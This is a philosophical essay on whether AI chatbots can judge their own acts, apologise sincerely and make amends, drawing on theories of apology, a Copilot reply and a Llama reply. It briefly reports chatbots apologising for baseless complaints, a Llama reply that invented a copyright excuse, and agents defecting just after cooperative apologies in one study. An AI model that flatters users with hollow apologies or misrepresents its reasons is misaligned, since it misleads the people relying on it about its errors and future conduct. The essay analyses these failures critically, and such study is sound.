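# Can AI systems judge their own actions, apologise and make amends?

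## What an apology is, and what repentance adds

An apology is a speech act in which someone acknowledges a wrong as their own to the person they wronged. Repentance is the longer process that an apology is usually part of. It begins when the wrongdoer recognises the wrong, continues through regret, admission and repair, and, if completed, ends with the wrongdoer not doing it again. Philosophers, theologians and lawyers have written about both, almost always with human beings in mind. Chatbots now routinely produce sentences such as "I apologise for the confusion", which raises the question of whether an artificial agent could do what people do when they own up and make amends, or could only produce the words. Answering that question requires a fairly exact account of how people apologise and repent.

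### Doing something by saying it

The British philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that some sentences do not report anything. When a judge passes down a verdict or an umpire calls a play, the utterance itself changes the situation, provided that the right person makes it in the right circumstances. Austin named such utterances performatives, and apologising was one of his standard examples. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, quote his remark that "I apologize" is "clearly a performative utterance, going through the ritual of apologizing". Compare "I am angry", which describes the speaker and may be false. "I apologise" can be sincere or insincere, but it cannot be inaccurate. (It does rest on a record of what happened, and that record can be wrong.)

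People also say "sorry" when they aren't apologising. The philosopher Nick Smith (2013), in *Just Apologies*, complains that some researchers count every use of the word as an apology, including "I'm sorry your grandmother passed away", which expresses sympathy but admits no wrongdoing. Marks, in *Apt Apologies*, gives a nastier example, "I am sorry you were put off by my remark", which sounds sympathetic but hints that the hearer is at fault for being too sensitive.

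Someone who makes an excuse admits that something bad happened but argues that they are not to blame for it, or are less to blame than it seems. An explanation gives the causes and may leave open who is to blame; a good apology usually includes one. Someone who offers a justification argues that the act was right, as Socrates did at his trial. Plato's version of that speech is called the *Apology* in the older sense of a defence, and Socrates expresses no regret in it.

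Merely admitting wrongdoing is harder to tell from apologising, because the speaker does accept that the act was wrong. Bovens (2021), in *Coping*, discusses the footballer Zinedine Zidane, who head-butted Marco Materazzi in the 2006 World Cup final after a string of insults. Zidane later admitted on television that the act was inexcusable, and apologised to fans and educators but not to Materazzi. He said he had no regrets, because regret would concede that the insults were right.

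These distinctions affect how people respond to an apology. In experiments reported by Smith, the legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt tested whether people would accept an offer to settle a legal claim. With no apology, 52 per cent were inclined to accept. A full apology, in which the offender took responsibility, raised this to 73 per cent, while a partial apology lowered it to 35 per cent. The partial apology also reduced rejections, from 43 to 25 per cent, so the lower acceptance does not show that it made people angrier. More people were unsure, with 40 per cent not knowing what to do.

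### Smith's twelve elements

Smith calls the fullest kind of apology a categorical apology, and his 2008 book *I Was Wrong* describes twelve elements of it. Smith's *Guidelines for Evaluating Apologies and Remorse in Criminal Contexts* (2017) turns them into questions for judges and other officials who must decide whether an offender's remorse is real. It counts thirteen elements because it lists reform and redress separately. The table describes the twelve in plain words and gives a typical way of falling short of each.

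| Group | What the apologiser does | A way of falling short |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and blame | Says in detail what happened | "I used poor judgment" |
| | Accepts blame for it | "I am so sorry that this occurred" |
| | Has the standing to apologise, as the one to blame | A parent apologises for a grown child |
| | Names each harm separately | Apologises only for the smallest one |
| Recognition of the victim | Names the moral principle at stake | Calls the act wrong only because it is illegal |
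| | Shares that principle | Understands the rule and does not believe in it |
| | Treats the victim as someone to answer to | Speaks to the court and ignores the victim |
| | Delivers the apology to the victim | Keeps it private, or tells a third party |
| Intention and emotion | Regrets the act itself and wishes it undone | "It was the best choice I had" |
| | Apologises for the victim's sake | Apologises to get a lighter sentence |
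| | Feels sorrow, guilt and sympathy | Weeps a great deal and accepts no blame |
| Reform and redress | Does not do it again, and repairs the harm as far as possible | Promises both and does neither |

Some of these elements are easier to fake than others. Anyone with a good lawyer can produce a detailed statement, so Smith gives a lot of weight to evidence that required a sacrifice from the offender, such as a confession made before prosecutors had a case. He also thinks a small sum that a poor prisoner worked hard to earn can show more contrition than a large cheque from a rich, unmoved one. He treats emotion as only one element among many and warns officials not to overvalue dramatic displays of it.

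Smith offers the list as "a kind of benchmark for apologetic meaning", in a phrase quoted by Magnus and colleagues, rather than as a set of necessary conditions. In *Just Apologies* he rejects the yes-or-no question of whether a given speech act "is or is not" an apology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Apology* gives a stricter reading of Smith, on which an apology that fails on any of the twelve items is to that extent not a proper apology. Smith's own wording supports the looser reading, and so does ordinary life, where a two-sentence apology for a forgotten errand is perfectly good even though it leaves out half the list.

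Rote apologies, which are stock expressions of regret with little or no moral weight, are at the bottom of the scale. The standard example is the recording that plays while a caller waits for the bank: "We apologize for the delay." Magnus and colleagues observe that it acknowledges a fact and reaches the person affected, but does little else.

Suppose Jill tells Jack a scandalous secret and he betrays her by passing it on. Before she comes to him, he goes to her and says whom he told and what he said. He admits that he did it on purpose, to make himself interesting for an evening, and that he had no right to use her trust that way. He does not say he is sorry she is upset. He asks what would help and, if she wants him to, goes back to the people he told. He has met more or less every element only when, a year later, someone else confides in him and he keeps quiet.

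A victim's reaction does not show how full an apology was, because even formulaic words work on people. Smith describes a 2009 study from Nottingham in which 45 per cent of aggrieved customers withdrew their complaints after an electronic apology, against 23 per cent after an offer of cash, even though customers should have recognised the apology as a professional formula.

### What the victim gets

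In *The Apologetic Stance*, Helmreich (2015) uses a worse version of Jack's case to examine why it matters so much that somebody says the words. This Jack hides from Jill for days until she corners him. When she questions him, he admits that he told, that it was wrong and that he meant to do it. He also says that he regrets it because it was wrong, and that he won't do it again. Jill has now heard from Jack nearly every fact that an ideal apology would convey, but he still hasn't apologised, and she could fairly complain about that.

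So conveying information is not enough. Helmreich goes on to test several candidates for the missing ingredient.

One is feeling: perhaps Jack needed to show his regret. Helmreich answers with a dilemma. If regret means a pang that grips the speaker at that moment, then nobody could apologise on time, because pangs do not come on demand. If it means a settled view that the act was wrong, then expressing it amounts to stating a belief, and Jack has already done that. (This seems a little quick. People can have a feeling, as they have a grief, without being in the grip of it during every minute of the day, and an apology might express that.)

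An apology also doesn't require a promise to reform, since people apologise sincerely to the dying, where there is no future conduct to promise. Compensation isn't enough to make an apology either. If Albie takes Annie's book without asking and later hands her the price of a new one, he does exactly what he would do if it were acceptable to take people's books and then pay for them. So payment alone can't show that the act was wrong even when paid for.

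On Helmreich's own account, someone who wrongs another person and then carries on as before treats her as someone it was all right to wrong, whatever he privately thinks. An apology ends this continuing mistreatment. The apologiser offers whatever repair he can, presents it as less than he owes, and asks the victim to accept it anyway. Helmreich calls this taking a stance, by which he means accepting a claim about what is right or valuable and acting on it, or being disposed to, because of that claim. The apologiser accepts that he owed it to the victim not to do what he did and that he cannot fully make up for it. Saying so to her also gives her a right to hold him to it, for example by reminding him that he apologised if he later brags about the episode.

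In Pamela Hieronymi's account, which Helmreich summarises, a past wrong remains a threat because it revealed that the offender regards the victim as someone he can wrong. An apology withdraws that threat, and by accepting it the victim, in words that Magnus and colleagues quote, "in some way ratifies, or makes real, the offender's change of heart". Adrienne Martin argues that an apology reaffirms commitments to the victim that the offender should have had all along. Helmreich objects that these views explain apology by what it reveals, and the cornered Jack had already revealed a great deal. The objection has some force, but all three accounts require an offender who can hold a commitment over time and a victim who can accept or refuse it.

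Forgiveness is a further step, and it is the victim's to give. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an offender who has apologised and shown remorse still has no right to it. For Bovens, accepting an apology means treating the offender as a moral equal again, while forgiving also means letting go of resentment. A victim may therefore accept an apology and still be unable to forgive.

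### Regret, guilt, shame and remorse

These four often occur together, and writers use the words in different ways. A case adapted from Bovens helps to distinguish them. A doctor chooses the treatment that all the evidence favours, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction that nobody could have foreseen. The doctor feels regret, a wish that things had gone differently. Bovens holds that she owes no apology, since she did nothing wrong, though she may well say she is sorry for how it turned out.

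If the allergy had instead been in the patient's file and the doctor had not opened it, she might feel guilt, shame or remorse. Guilt is her recognition, usually painful, that she did wrong. Shame is about herself, as the kind of doctor who skips the file. Remorse is pain at having wronged this patient, and it brings a wish to undo the act and, since she cannot, to make amends to the family. She could have some of these without the others. A doctor who thinks mainly of her licence has regret of a kind, and perhaps shame, but no remorse. Guilt without shame is also common. Bovens points out that people genuinely apologise for forgetting their chores without feeling ashamed.

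Courts have to make these distinctions in practice. Smith cites a defendant who told the court, "I regret getting in the situation that I got in", and wanted to return to his family. The appeal judges concluded that he was sorry for what he had done to himself. Smith is more careful than the judges, noting that regret for oneself can still motivate reform and that inarticulate people may have better feelings than they manage to express.

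Marks disagrees with Bovens about blameless harm. He thinks that people sometimes have a duty to take a share of responsibility for pure accidents, because doing so makes them more alert to the unintended effects of their actions. His chemistry teacher corrected him with "You broke it" when he said that a test tube had broken.

### The longer course

Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher and jurist, set out the classical sequence of repentance in the Laws of Repentance, part of his legal code, the *Mishneh Torah*. The sinner abandons the sin, resolves not to return to it, regrets it and confesses it aloud. If the sin harmed another person, the sinner must also pay what he owes and go to that person to seek forgiveness. Bovens also quotes Maimonides's description of penitents as humble and modest. Helmreich cites him as the leading example of a demanding view that the offender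 should try to soothe the victim's resentment even when it is unjustified.

Maimonides also writes that repentance is complete when a person has the opportunity and the power to commit the same sin again, but refrains because he has repented, not out of fear or lack of strength.

Smith reaches a similar view without the theology. He argues that an offender shows reform by resisting similar temptations, and that the reform becomes more credible as she resists more of them over a longer time. He points out that a judge who sentences an offender a year after an assault has very little record to go on, and if the offender spent that year in prison, she may have faced nothing like the original temptation. Good behaviour is weak evidence of reform when the offender had no chance to misbehave. If she relapses, everyone has reason to reconsider her earlier apologies and give them less credit.

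Apology is harder to assess when a person knows he will repeat the fault. Marks once lived with a man who kept stepping on his foot, sincerely regretted it every time, and could not stop. Marks came to think that an apology may be inappropriate for a fault that one has honestly tried and failed to uproot. Bovens leans the other way, though he admits that he has no full answer. He borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a person is offered a large reward for intending today to drink a nasty toxin tomorrow, whether or not he then drinks it. He cannot form the intention if he expects to have no reason to drink the toxin tomorrow. Similarly, a weak-willed man who knows himself well seems unable to intend to change, so only the self-deceived could apologise. Bovens finds this hard to accept, and he is surely right that couples apologise for the same failing year after year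 and mean it. Such an apology has some value, but it cannot give the assurance that comes with a kept resolution.

He also limits how much the wrongdoer has to reform. A man who apologises for swindling an old woman out of her savings must not be planning another swindle, but he need not give up drinking.

It can be hard to decide how much someone owes in amends, because the badness of an act doesn't always match the size of the harm. In one of Bovens's examples, a doctor maliciously gives a patient what he believes to be an overdose, to free a bed, and it happens to cure the patient. The act is vile but injures no one. In the opposite case, someone gives a small shove to a person with an unusually fragile skull and does serious harm. Bovens proposes two kinds of amends, those that convey respect, such as a public admission, and those that repair harm, such as payment. The doctor owes the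 first kind, and the person who gave the shove owes some of both.

### Four questions about machines

Apologising takes several abilities that humans usually have together, so people rarely ask about them separately. A machine may have some without the others, so whether it can apologise becomes four separate questions.

An AI system could judge its own act only if it had an accurate record of what it did and some grasp of which principle it broke. A system that apologises whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified, is not judging what it did.

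Magnus and colleagues argue that present chatbots cannot mean their apologies because they lack beliefs, intentions and moral agency. Theories differ on how far a sincere apology depends on emotion. Helmreich leaves feelings out of his definition of the apologetic stance, though he adds that "a human being can hardly meet" the conditions for taking it "unfeelingly". He allows that countries and corporations could be different.

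An AI system has standing to apologise for a wrong only if it can be responsible for that wrong. If the blame lies with the company that built the system or the person who used it, the system's apology is like the parent's in the table.

To make amends, an AI system needs some means of repair, and its conduct must change and stay changed when the same situation recurs. This is the only one of the four that an observer can check without settling what, if anything, the machine feels.

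## Whether a machine could mean an apology

Chatbot apologies vary in how specific they are. Magnus and colleagues, who collected examples in 2023 and 2024, start with an all-purpose line from ChatGPT regretting that its previous response may have been unclear. Other apologies refer to what happened in the conversation. One user asked a version of Llama for links to its sources and got a refusal, which a later reply explained by the risk of breaching copyright. When the user objected that this made no sense, the next reply withdrew the explanation, with the words "I shouldn't have made any claims about copyright infringement", and apologised for the confusion. Google's Gemini produced a story in which the surgeon was a "tall, lean man". When the user asked why it had assumed a man, the reply blamed "a subconscious bias on my part".

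They argue that all of these are rote apologies at most, with no more moral weight than a bank's hold message. The replies seem to carry more weight because nobody wrote them in advance. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how users judge chatbot apologies, also observes that unscripted output can look more like an empathic or explanatory apology than a rote one.

### The $130 reply

In October 2024 a user began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that an answer it gave "the other day" was wrong and that the mistake had cost $130. The reply began with "I'm really sorry to hear that" and a remark about how frustrating such a loss can be. It included a request for the topic, so that Copilot could give correct information "this time", and ended with a line about the user's trust and a wish to "help make things right". The table compares the reply with Smith's twelve elements.

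| Element | Copilot's reply |
|---|---|
| Detailed facts | Missing: the reply has to ask what the topic was |
| Blame | Missing: it mentions "incorrect information" but not whose |
| Standing | Doubtful, if the blame lies with Microsoft |
| Each harm | Partly there: it mentions lost money and frustration |
| Moral principle | Missing |
| Shared principle | Missing, since it names none |
| Victim as someone to answer to | Courteous, but gives no account of the error |
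| Delivery to the victim | Present |
| Regret for the act | Missing: it is sorry "to hear" of the loss |
| Apology for the victim's sake | Suggested by the wording only |
| Sorrow, guilt, sympathy | Words of sympathy only |
| Reform and redress | A correct answer next time, and nothing towards the $130 |

Most of these failures are in the wording, and a human clerk who sent the same message would fail in the same ways. "I'm really sorry to hear that" is closer to condolence than to apology. A better reply would say what the wrong answer was, admit who gave it and explain how to claim the money back. Copilot also took the user's word for everything. Its reply gave no sign that a record of the earlier conversation was available, and a careful clerk would have looked for one before apologising.

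Better wording can't supply all the elements of an apology, though, because the speaker also has to share the principle, act for the victim's sake and feel sorrow. Magnus and colleagues accept that the sympathetic sentence could meet the emotional requirement if a person said it, but they think it is just more words when it comes from Copilot.

The list of twelve features isn't enough to show whether a chatbot can apologise. If the features form a cluster, so that each one counts towards something being an apology at all, Copilot's reply has too few of them to qualify. But Smith uses them as a benchmark, so a reply that lacks many of them could still be an apology. Anyone who wants to show that chatbots cannot apologise therefore has to look at the speaker as well as the words.

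### Why apologising takes more than asserting

Philosophers have argued more about whether chatbots can assert things than about whether they can apologise. On a common view, a sincere assertion requires a speaker who believes what she says and intends to communicate it. If chatbots have neither beliefs nor intentions, they can't assert anything, so they can't apologise either. Magnus and colleagues find this plausible, but for readers who don't, they give two reasons why a machine that could assert things might still be unable to apologise.

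Apologising is performative. A stranger can tell Jill that Jack passed on her secret, and she learns as much as if Jack had told her himself, but the stranger can't apologise for it. Having accurate beliefs about a wrong doesn't give someone the agency or the social standing that an apologiser needs to change how things are between two parties.

Their other reason is that a chatbot does not gain beliefs about itself by repeating first-person sentences. Its training text contains an enormous number of these, but other people wrote them about themselves. Similarly, someone who hears a man say "I am angry" comes to believe that he is angry, not that she is. An apology requires beliefs about oneself, because whoever apologises must believe "I did this to you", and not only that a mistake occurred.

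They add an argument from what apologies are for. An apology is a way to repair a relationship, and a victim who accepts one takes the offender to be answerable for what he does and able to commit himself to doing better. Both parties have to recognise each other as moral agents, and the offender has to be able to change his behaviour on purpose. Chatbots, according to Magnus and colleagues, cannot make plans or cultivate a long-term relationship. Many of them keep nothing once the user closes the window. Even if a chatbot did better after apologising, the improvement wouldn't show that the apology had expressed a decision to improve. (The company might have released a new version in the meantime.)

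Chatbots also tend to apologise even when a complaint has no basis. A person who did this to smooth things over might be showing deference, but the apology would not be sincere.

Smith allows for apologies in which one party lacks moral agency. He imagines apologising to his dog for neglecting it, and thinks this could mean a good deal to him. His example may show that a person could meaningfully apologise to a chatbot, but as Magnus and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that a chatbot or a dog could apologise to a person.

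### Pretending that a chatbot has apologised

Perhaps the user can supply the meaning that the machine's words lack. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks the statements present chatbots produce are literally meaningless, because no communicative intention lies behind them. In his view, people who read them as meaningful are usually not confused but playing a game of make-believe.

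Mallory's best-known case is ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she typed. He took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory doubts that she was deluded, because if she had believed the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching the computer off at night. She seems to him more like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death, and she may simply have wanted privacy.

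The theory of make-believe comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who uses *prop* to mean a real object that determines what the players are to imagine. A child who plays firefighter on a couch cares about the imagined fire engine, and a bathtub would do as well as the couch. Walton calls this content-oriented make-believe. In prop-oriented make-believe, people pretend in order to learn about the prop itself, as when someone finds a patch of sky by looking up from Orion's belt and imagines a hunter to learn where the real stars are. Mallory thinks people use chatbots in the same way. When Siri answers that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou, the user goes along with the pretence that somebody told her so, and learns the capital.

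Magnus and colleagues accept this account of assertion for the sake of argument and then ask what a user would gain by treating an apology the same way. If she pretends that a chatbot has apologised, then within the pretence the chatbot is sorry, accepts blame and means to do better. But this is only about an imaginary chatbot, and it doesn't help her find her way around the world the way Orion does. They imagine a computer game character who apologises for forgetting the player's actual birthday. The player can enjoy the apology, but she learns nothing from it. They conclude that chatbot output may work as quasi-assertion and still fail as quasi-apology, which would be output that is not an apology but that a user could sensibly treat as one.

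They concede that pretending to apologise would be useful if a chatbot apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none. A user who got a long apology for a wrong drug dose and a brief one for a wrong film date would then learn something about how serious each mistake was.

The usefulness of a quasi-apology therefore depends on calibration, which engineers can measure and improve. A quasi-apology could be as simple as a warning light that glows brighter for worse errors, which would carry the same information without apologising to anyone.

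Pretence may have other uses. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, also treat dealings with artificial agents as make-believe, and argue that these dealings can steady, subdue, prolong or intensify a person's real emotions. Magnus and colleagues require that the pretence "serve some purpose beyond furthering the fiction itself". Calming an angry user seems to be such a purpose, though they could fairly answer that it may be a bad one. The user who lost $130 might feel soothed by Copilot's reply and never ask anyone for a refund. Friend and Goffin, in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, describe a wider worry that people who respond to empathetic chatbots as if they were persons become vulnerable to emotional dependency and exploitation.

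### Which premises will last

Magnus and colleagues first posted their paper in December 2024, and some of their premises describe the products of that time. One is that chatbots forget, though they note that better versions already let earlier conversations guide later ones if users have the feature and leave it on. Another is that chatbots apologise on demand, but a machine need not give in to every complaint.

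Evidence on whether language models change their conduct after apologising now varies by model. *From Apology to Action* (2026) tested pairs of language-model agents that could apologise, pay compensation and then cooperate or defect. With GPT-5.5 and Gemini, compensation often accompanied mutual cooperation. In other exchanges, both agents defected again just after cooperative language and payment. The study does not claim that any agent felt remorse or intended anything, but its results make it harder to base an argument on how chatbots in general behave after apologising.

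Memory would remove a practical obstacle, because a system with a record of the wrong answer could say what it did, and a user could hold it to what it said. Memory alone would not answer the point about a change of heart, because a system can keep a record of a mistake without resolving to act differently.

Other premises are about machines in general, namely that they feel nothing and have no first-person attitudes. The claim that they lack beliefs and intentions falls somewhere in between, because researchers can look for evidence inside the models. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think some of that evidence is encouraging. They cite Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found patterns of internal activity in two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as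 true and vice versa. Another team found compact internal states that correspond to tasks, such as translating a text or naming an antonym. Activating such a state could start the task, and interfering with the state could stop it, which is part of what an intention does in a person.

Williams and Bayne propose a middle category for chatbots, the *proto-asserter*, and don't conclude that chatbots believe things in the full sense. Their example of a proto-asserter is a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She hardly meets the usual conditions for assertion, but she is plainly on the way to meeting them. Chatbots have a different mix of the relevant abilities. They explain and defend what they say far better than a toddler does, but their grasp of other people's mental states is brittle at best.

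They don't discuss apology, but the idea extends to it fairly naturally. Parents make small children say sorry long before the children can mean it, and eventually the children do mean it. The philosophers Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object that speech acts such as promising and asserting don't come in degrees. The objection seems weaker for apologies, which Smith already grades by how much they contain.

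A harder objection to meet comes from Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who argue that a speaker can assert something only if others can sanction her for getting it wrong, and that she can be sanctioned only if losing credibility makes her worse off. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a button to report errors. It responds to criticism, but nothing is bad for it. Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer also lacks the other marks of assertion, such as the ability to explain itself, and that adding them would make it less intuitive that the thermometer can't assert anything. That reply is reasonable for assertion, but someone who apologises also submits to blame and accepts that she owes the other person something. If nothing can be bad for a system, it's hard to see what it gives up by doing so.

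The evidence on belief-like states also does little to confirm or refute the first-person premise, because a model may track whether a statement about the world is true without representing itself as the one who got something wrong. The "I am angry" argument shows that repeating other people's first-person sentences isn't enough to give a system attitudes about itself, but it doesn't rule out that a system trained on such sentences could acquire those attitudes.

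Suppose an AI system reads in a log that "assistant 4" has been giving patients the wrong dose, and then discovers that it is assistant 4. If it stops, checks its recent answers and warns the people who received them, the discovery has affected it much as realising "it was me" affects a person. The Llama reply that withdrew the copyright excuse faintly resembles this. The reply is weak evidence, because a novelist could write the same lines for a character, but it suggests what stronger evidence would look like.

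### Whether sincerity requires feeling

If a machine had a record of its act, believed the act was wrong and could represent itself as the one who did it, would it also have to feel bad to mean an apology?

Many people would say that meaning an apology requires suffering, and courts often talk as if it does. *When sorry is the hardest game to play*, a lecture on AI apologies, quotes research on sentencing in which genuine remorse was the most common mitigating factor for every type of offence except robbery and sexual offences. It also quotes a Rhode Island court that in 2002 found "no salt in the offender's tears". The lecturer points out that the German for "I'm sorry", *es tut mir leid*, contains the word for suffering, and that "sorry" is related to "sore".

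If a sincere apology requires felt remorse, it would be hard for a machine to make one. A research abstract carried by Neuroscience News raises the question of how a digital system could have feelings and bodily sensations, which seem to depend on having a living body. Nobody has a direct test for feeling in a machine, so on this view the sincerity of even the most carefully made machine apology would be uncertain at best. The requirement is also hard to square with ordinary human apologies. As Helmreich points out, pangs of remorse do not come on demand, and most people who apologise for being ten minutes late feel very little.

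A second position holds that a functional emotion is enough for a machine to mean an apology. This is a state that plays the same role as remorse, whether or not the machine feels anything. In *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions*, Díaz and Blatter write that an emotion typically involves a feeling, changes in the body, an evaluation of what happened, a strong tendency to act in a certain way, and an underlying concern that explains why the person minds. Theorists disagree about which of these make up the emotion and which merely accompany it. Díaz and Blatter take no side, and ask when people have reason to respond to an emotional expression, for example by forgiving someone who expresses guilt.

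They argue that being genuine is neither necessary nor sufficient for an expression to give people reason to respond. A child who throws a tantrum because he can't have candy for dinner is truly angry, but his parents still shouldn't give him any. A robot built to frown and then attack the nearest person is perhaps not angry, but anyone who sees it frown should back away. People's reason to respond comes from whatever reliably accompanies the expression.

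A victim looking for remorse would look for three things: a judgement that the act was wrong, a tendency to put repairing the harm ahead of other aims, and a concern for her that explains both. A machine might have the first two without any feeling, though researchers have begun to look for emotion-like states in language models. It is more doubtful that a machine could have the third. A system that repairs harm only because its training rewarded repair resembles an offender who apologises to get a lighter sentence. Forgiving means letting go of resentment towards someone, so a victim may also want to know whether the machine is someone she can forgive. Backing away from a frowning robot is different, because it makes sense even if nobody thinks the robot is angry.

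The third position requires neither feeling nor its functional equivalent. Helmreich's account comes close to this for countries and corporations, which might take the apologetic stance without emotion. The Wittgensteinian *When sorry is the hardest game to play* suggests a modest use for such apologies. When a bank's AI system refuses someone a credit card, a standard kind of explanation describes what she could have done differently, such as earning more than £30,000. This assumes that the refusal was correct. But she may have earned more than that and said so on the form, or the system may have accepted her if she had been a man. An apology would instead describe what the *system* should have done, which is valuable to the applicant even if neither the system nor anyone else feels bad about the refusal.

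Magnus and colleagues' argument that the chatbots they describe can't mean an apology would still apply if meaning one didn't require emotion. It depends mostly on the chatbots' lack of beliefs, commitments and agency, which even a stance without feeling requires.

The answer probably also depends on the wrong done. When a person or a machine forgets an errand or gets a date wrong, admitting the mistake and correcting it is enough. But a woman whose friend has betrayed her wants to know that it hurts him to have done it. If he said all the right things and kept every promise, but told her truthfully that he felt nothing, she would have reason to think his apology lacked something.

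### Judging by behaviour and by appearances

Since nobody can observe another's feelings directly, some philosophers think it is a mistake to demand more evidence of feelings from machines than from people. Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, calls his version of this view ethical behaviourism. He argues that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being that has moral status, meaning that people owe it something for its own sake, they should grant the robot the same status. He accepts that consciousness may be what ultimately matters, but argues that behaviour is the only evidence anyone has of it. On this view, even a philosopher's zombie, a being that acts exactly like a human but has no inner experience, should be treated like a human, because nobody could have grounds for treating it differently.

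*When sorry is the hardest game to play* applies this argument to apologies. Danaher uses the example of a friend who limps into the office complaining of a sore leg. If she runs up and down the street the next day and has complained to nobody else, there is reason to think she was faking, but not if she limps everywhere. By the same reasoning, if a machine admitted its faults before anyone complained, refused blame it didn't deserve, repaired what it could and didn't repeat the faults, nobody would be entitled to call its apologies fake just because it is a machine. The test is fair, and most of the chatbots in this debate fail it, for example by apologising for an error and making it again two replies later.

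Even if Danaher is right, showing that a machine deserves moral consideration would not show that it can answer for what it did. People have duties to mice and infants, for example, but neither can apologise.

Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, argues against treating behaviour as the only evidence of a machine's moral status. He imagines a robot animal that finds food like a hamster, roars like a lion when someone hits it, wags its tail like a dog and spins like a cat. It doesn't resemble any animal closely enough for a comparison, yet if a robot dog with the same processing abilities has moral status, so does this robot. Smids concludes that people infer the best explanation of behaviour rather than simply matching it, so how the machine came to be built and what its designers intended are also evidence.

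This matters a great deal for chatbots, because a system trained on human text and then rewarded for agreeable replies would produce apologetic sentences whether or not it had anything like remorse. Danaher answers a similar objection from Michael Hauskeller by pointing out that evolution shaped human beings too, and no one concludes that human pain is unreal. This reply shows that having been designed doesn't rule out an inner life, but it gives people no reason to ignore what they know about the design, and Smids is more convincing on that point.

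The two are closer than they look, however, because Danaher counts brain activity as observable behaviour, and by that standard measurements of a model's internal states should count too. Henry Shevlin goes further and would compare machines with humans and animals by their cognition. Danaher declines to adopt this standard in *What Matters for Moral Status* (2021), but it suits anyone who thinks a functional emotion is enough.

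According to the lecture, a better way to tell good machine apologies from bad ones without looking for inner states is to check whether they vary with what went wrong. The idea draws on Wittgenstein's example of a face with only five expressions, which snaps from one to the next. People might not be able to respond to its fixed smile as a smile, because a smile belongs to a face that changes gradually and subtly with what is going on. An apology that is the same for a lost comma and a lost house has a similar defect, which anyone can see from outside.

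Coeckelbergh (2012), in *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, gives the most weight to appearances. He divides the complaint that emotional robots deceive people into three claims: that the robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are unreal, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not. He thinks the first fails because present robots have no intentions and their designers usually want people to accept the robots, not to be deceived by them. Against the second, he argues that people happily respond to fictional characters in films and games, and he doubts that human emotions always express a true inner self. He suggests that people need emotional responses appropriate to the situation, from one another and from robots, and that humans and robots will both have to learn which responses are appropriate.

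This works better for entertainment than for apology. A child who watches a talking bear loses nothing by going along with it. But the recipient of an apology uses it to decide whether to trust the offender again, and if the appearance misleads her about what he will do next, she is harmed. Robert and Linda Sparrow raise a related worry about care robots for elderly people, who may feel loved only because they mistakenly believe the robot has properties it lacks. Coeckelbergh asks whether it matters where an emotion comes from if people enjoy the exchange, but it may well matter to someone deciding whether to rely on a machine again.

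He is more cautious about practice than theory. He advises designers who want people to trust their robots now to build ones that do not provoke the complaint about deception.

Magnus and colleagues give similar advice about chatbots. One option is to stop them using "I", which would prevent most misleading apologies. They accept that usability may justify keeping the first person. It may even justify elaborate apologies in future systems, if those systems can credibly signal that they will avoid an error, match the remorse they express to the harm, and don't apologise for correct answers. They also want chatbots to warn users off tasks they can't do reliably. Users should always know that they are dealing with a chatbot and who is responsible when it fails. A reply to the user who lost $130 could follow this advice by leaving out "sorry" and explaining that no record of the earlier conversation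 was available, that answers of this kind are sometimes wrong, and where to send a complaint to Microsoft.

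## Whether a machine could be responsible for the wrong

Even if Copilot's reply about the lost $130 had been perfectly worded and sincere, the apology could still have come from the wrong party, because a machine has standing to apologise only if people could rightly blame it for the wrong. Magnus and colleagues doubt that chatbots are moral agents of that kind. Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over whether machines can be responsible for wrongs, mostly with robots and weapons in mind.

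### What a moral agent needs

Moral agents are beings that can do right and wrong. The moral agents relevant to apology are those that can act for moral reasons and answer for what they do. But Semler's Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), lists eight things that writers have meant by the term, including having moral obligations, being open to praise and blame, being competent in moral matters and being answerable to others. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is a moral agent.

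In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders gave one of the most permissive accounts of agency. It sets three conditions: the agent and its surroundings must affect each other, the agent must be able to change its state without an outside prompt, and it must be able to change the rules by which it responds. Whether something qualifies depends on the level of abstraction, which is roughly how much detail an observer considers. A program may seem adaptable to someone who sees only its inputs and outputs, while the programmer who reads its code can see that it follows fixed rules. None of these conditions requires a mind, so a computer system can meet them.

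Floridi and Sanders separate moral agency from moral responsibility and claim only the first for machines, as Kureha (2023) points out in *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*. They don't claim that moral agency is enough for a machine to apologise. On their view, a spam filter that deletes a job offer might be the source of something bad, and its owners might be right to correct it, but the filter would not be to blame.

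Other philosophers ask for more. In Semler's survey, some require sentience, while others require emotion, understanding or the ability to act for reasons. These demands reflect older disagreements about people. Followers of Kant emphasise reason and followers of Hume emphasise emotion, and the two sides still argue over psychopaths, who may reason well but lack empathy.

Accounts that follow the British philosopher P. F. Strawson explain responsibility through how people treat one another. To regard someone as responsible is to be ready to resent, thank or forgive them, and a responsible agent is one who can take part in such exchanges. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that how much weight to give these "reactive attitudes" is still one of the main questions in the debate about machines. Apology is one of these exchanges, so this account bears on it most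 directly. The account is also hard to apply to machines, because people can resent an object, such as a printer, that is not responsible for anything.

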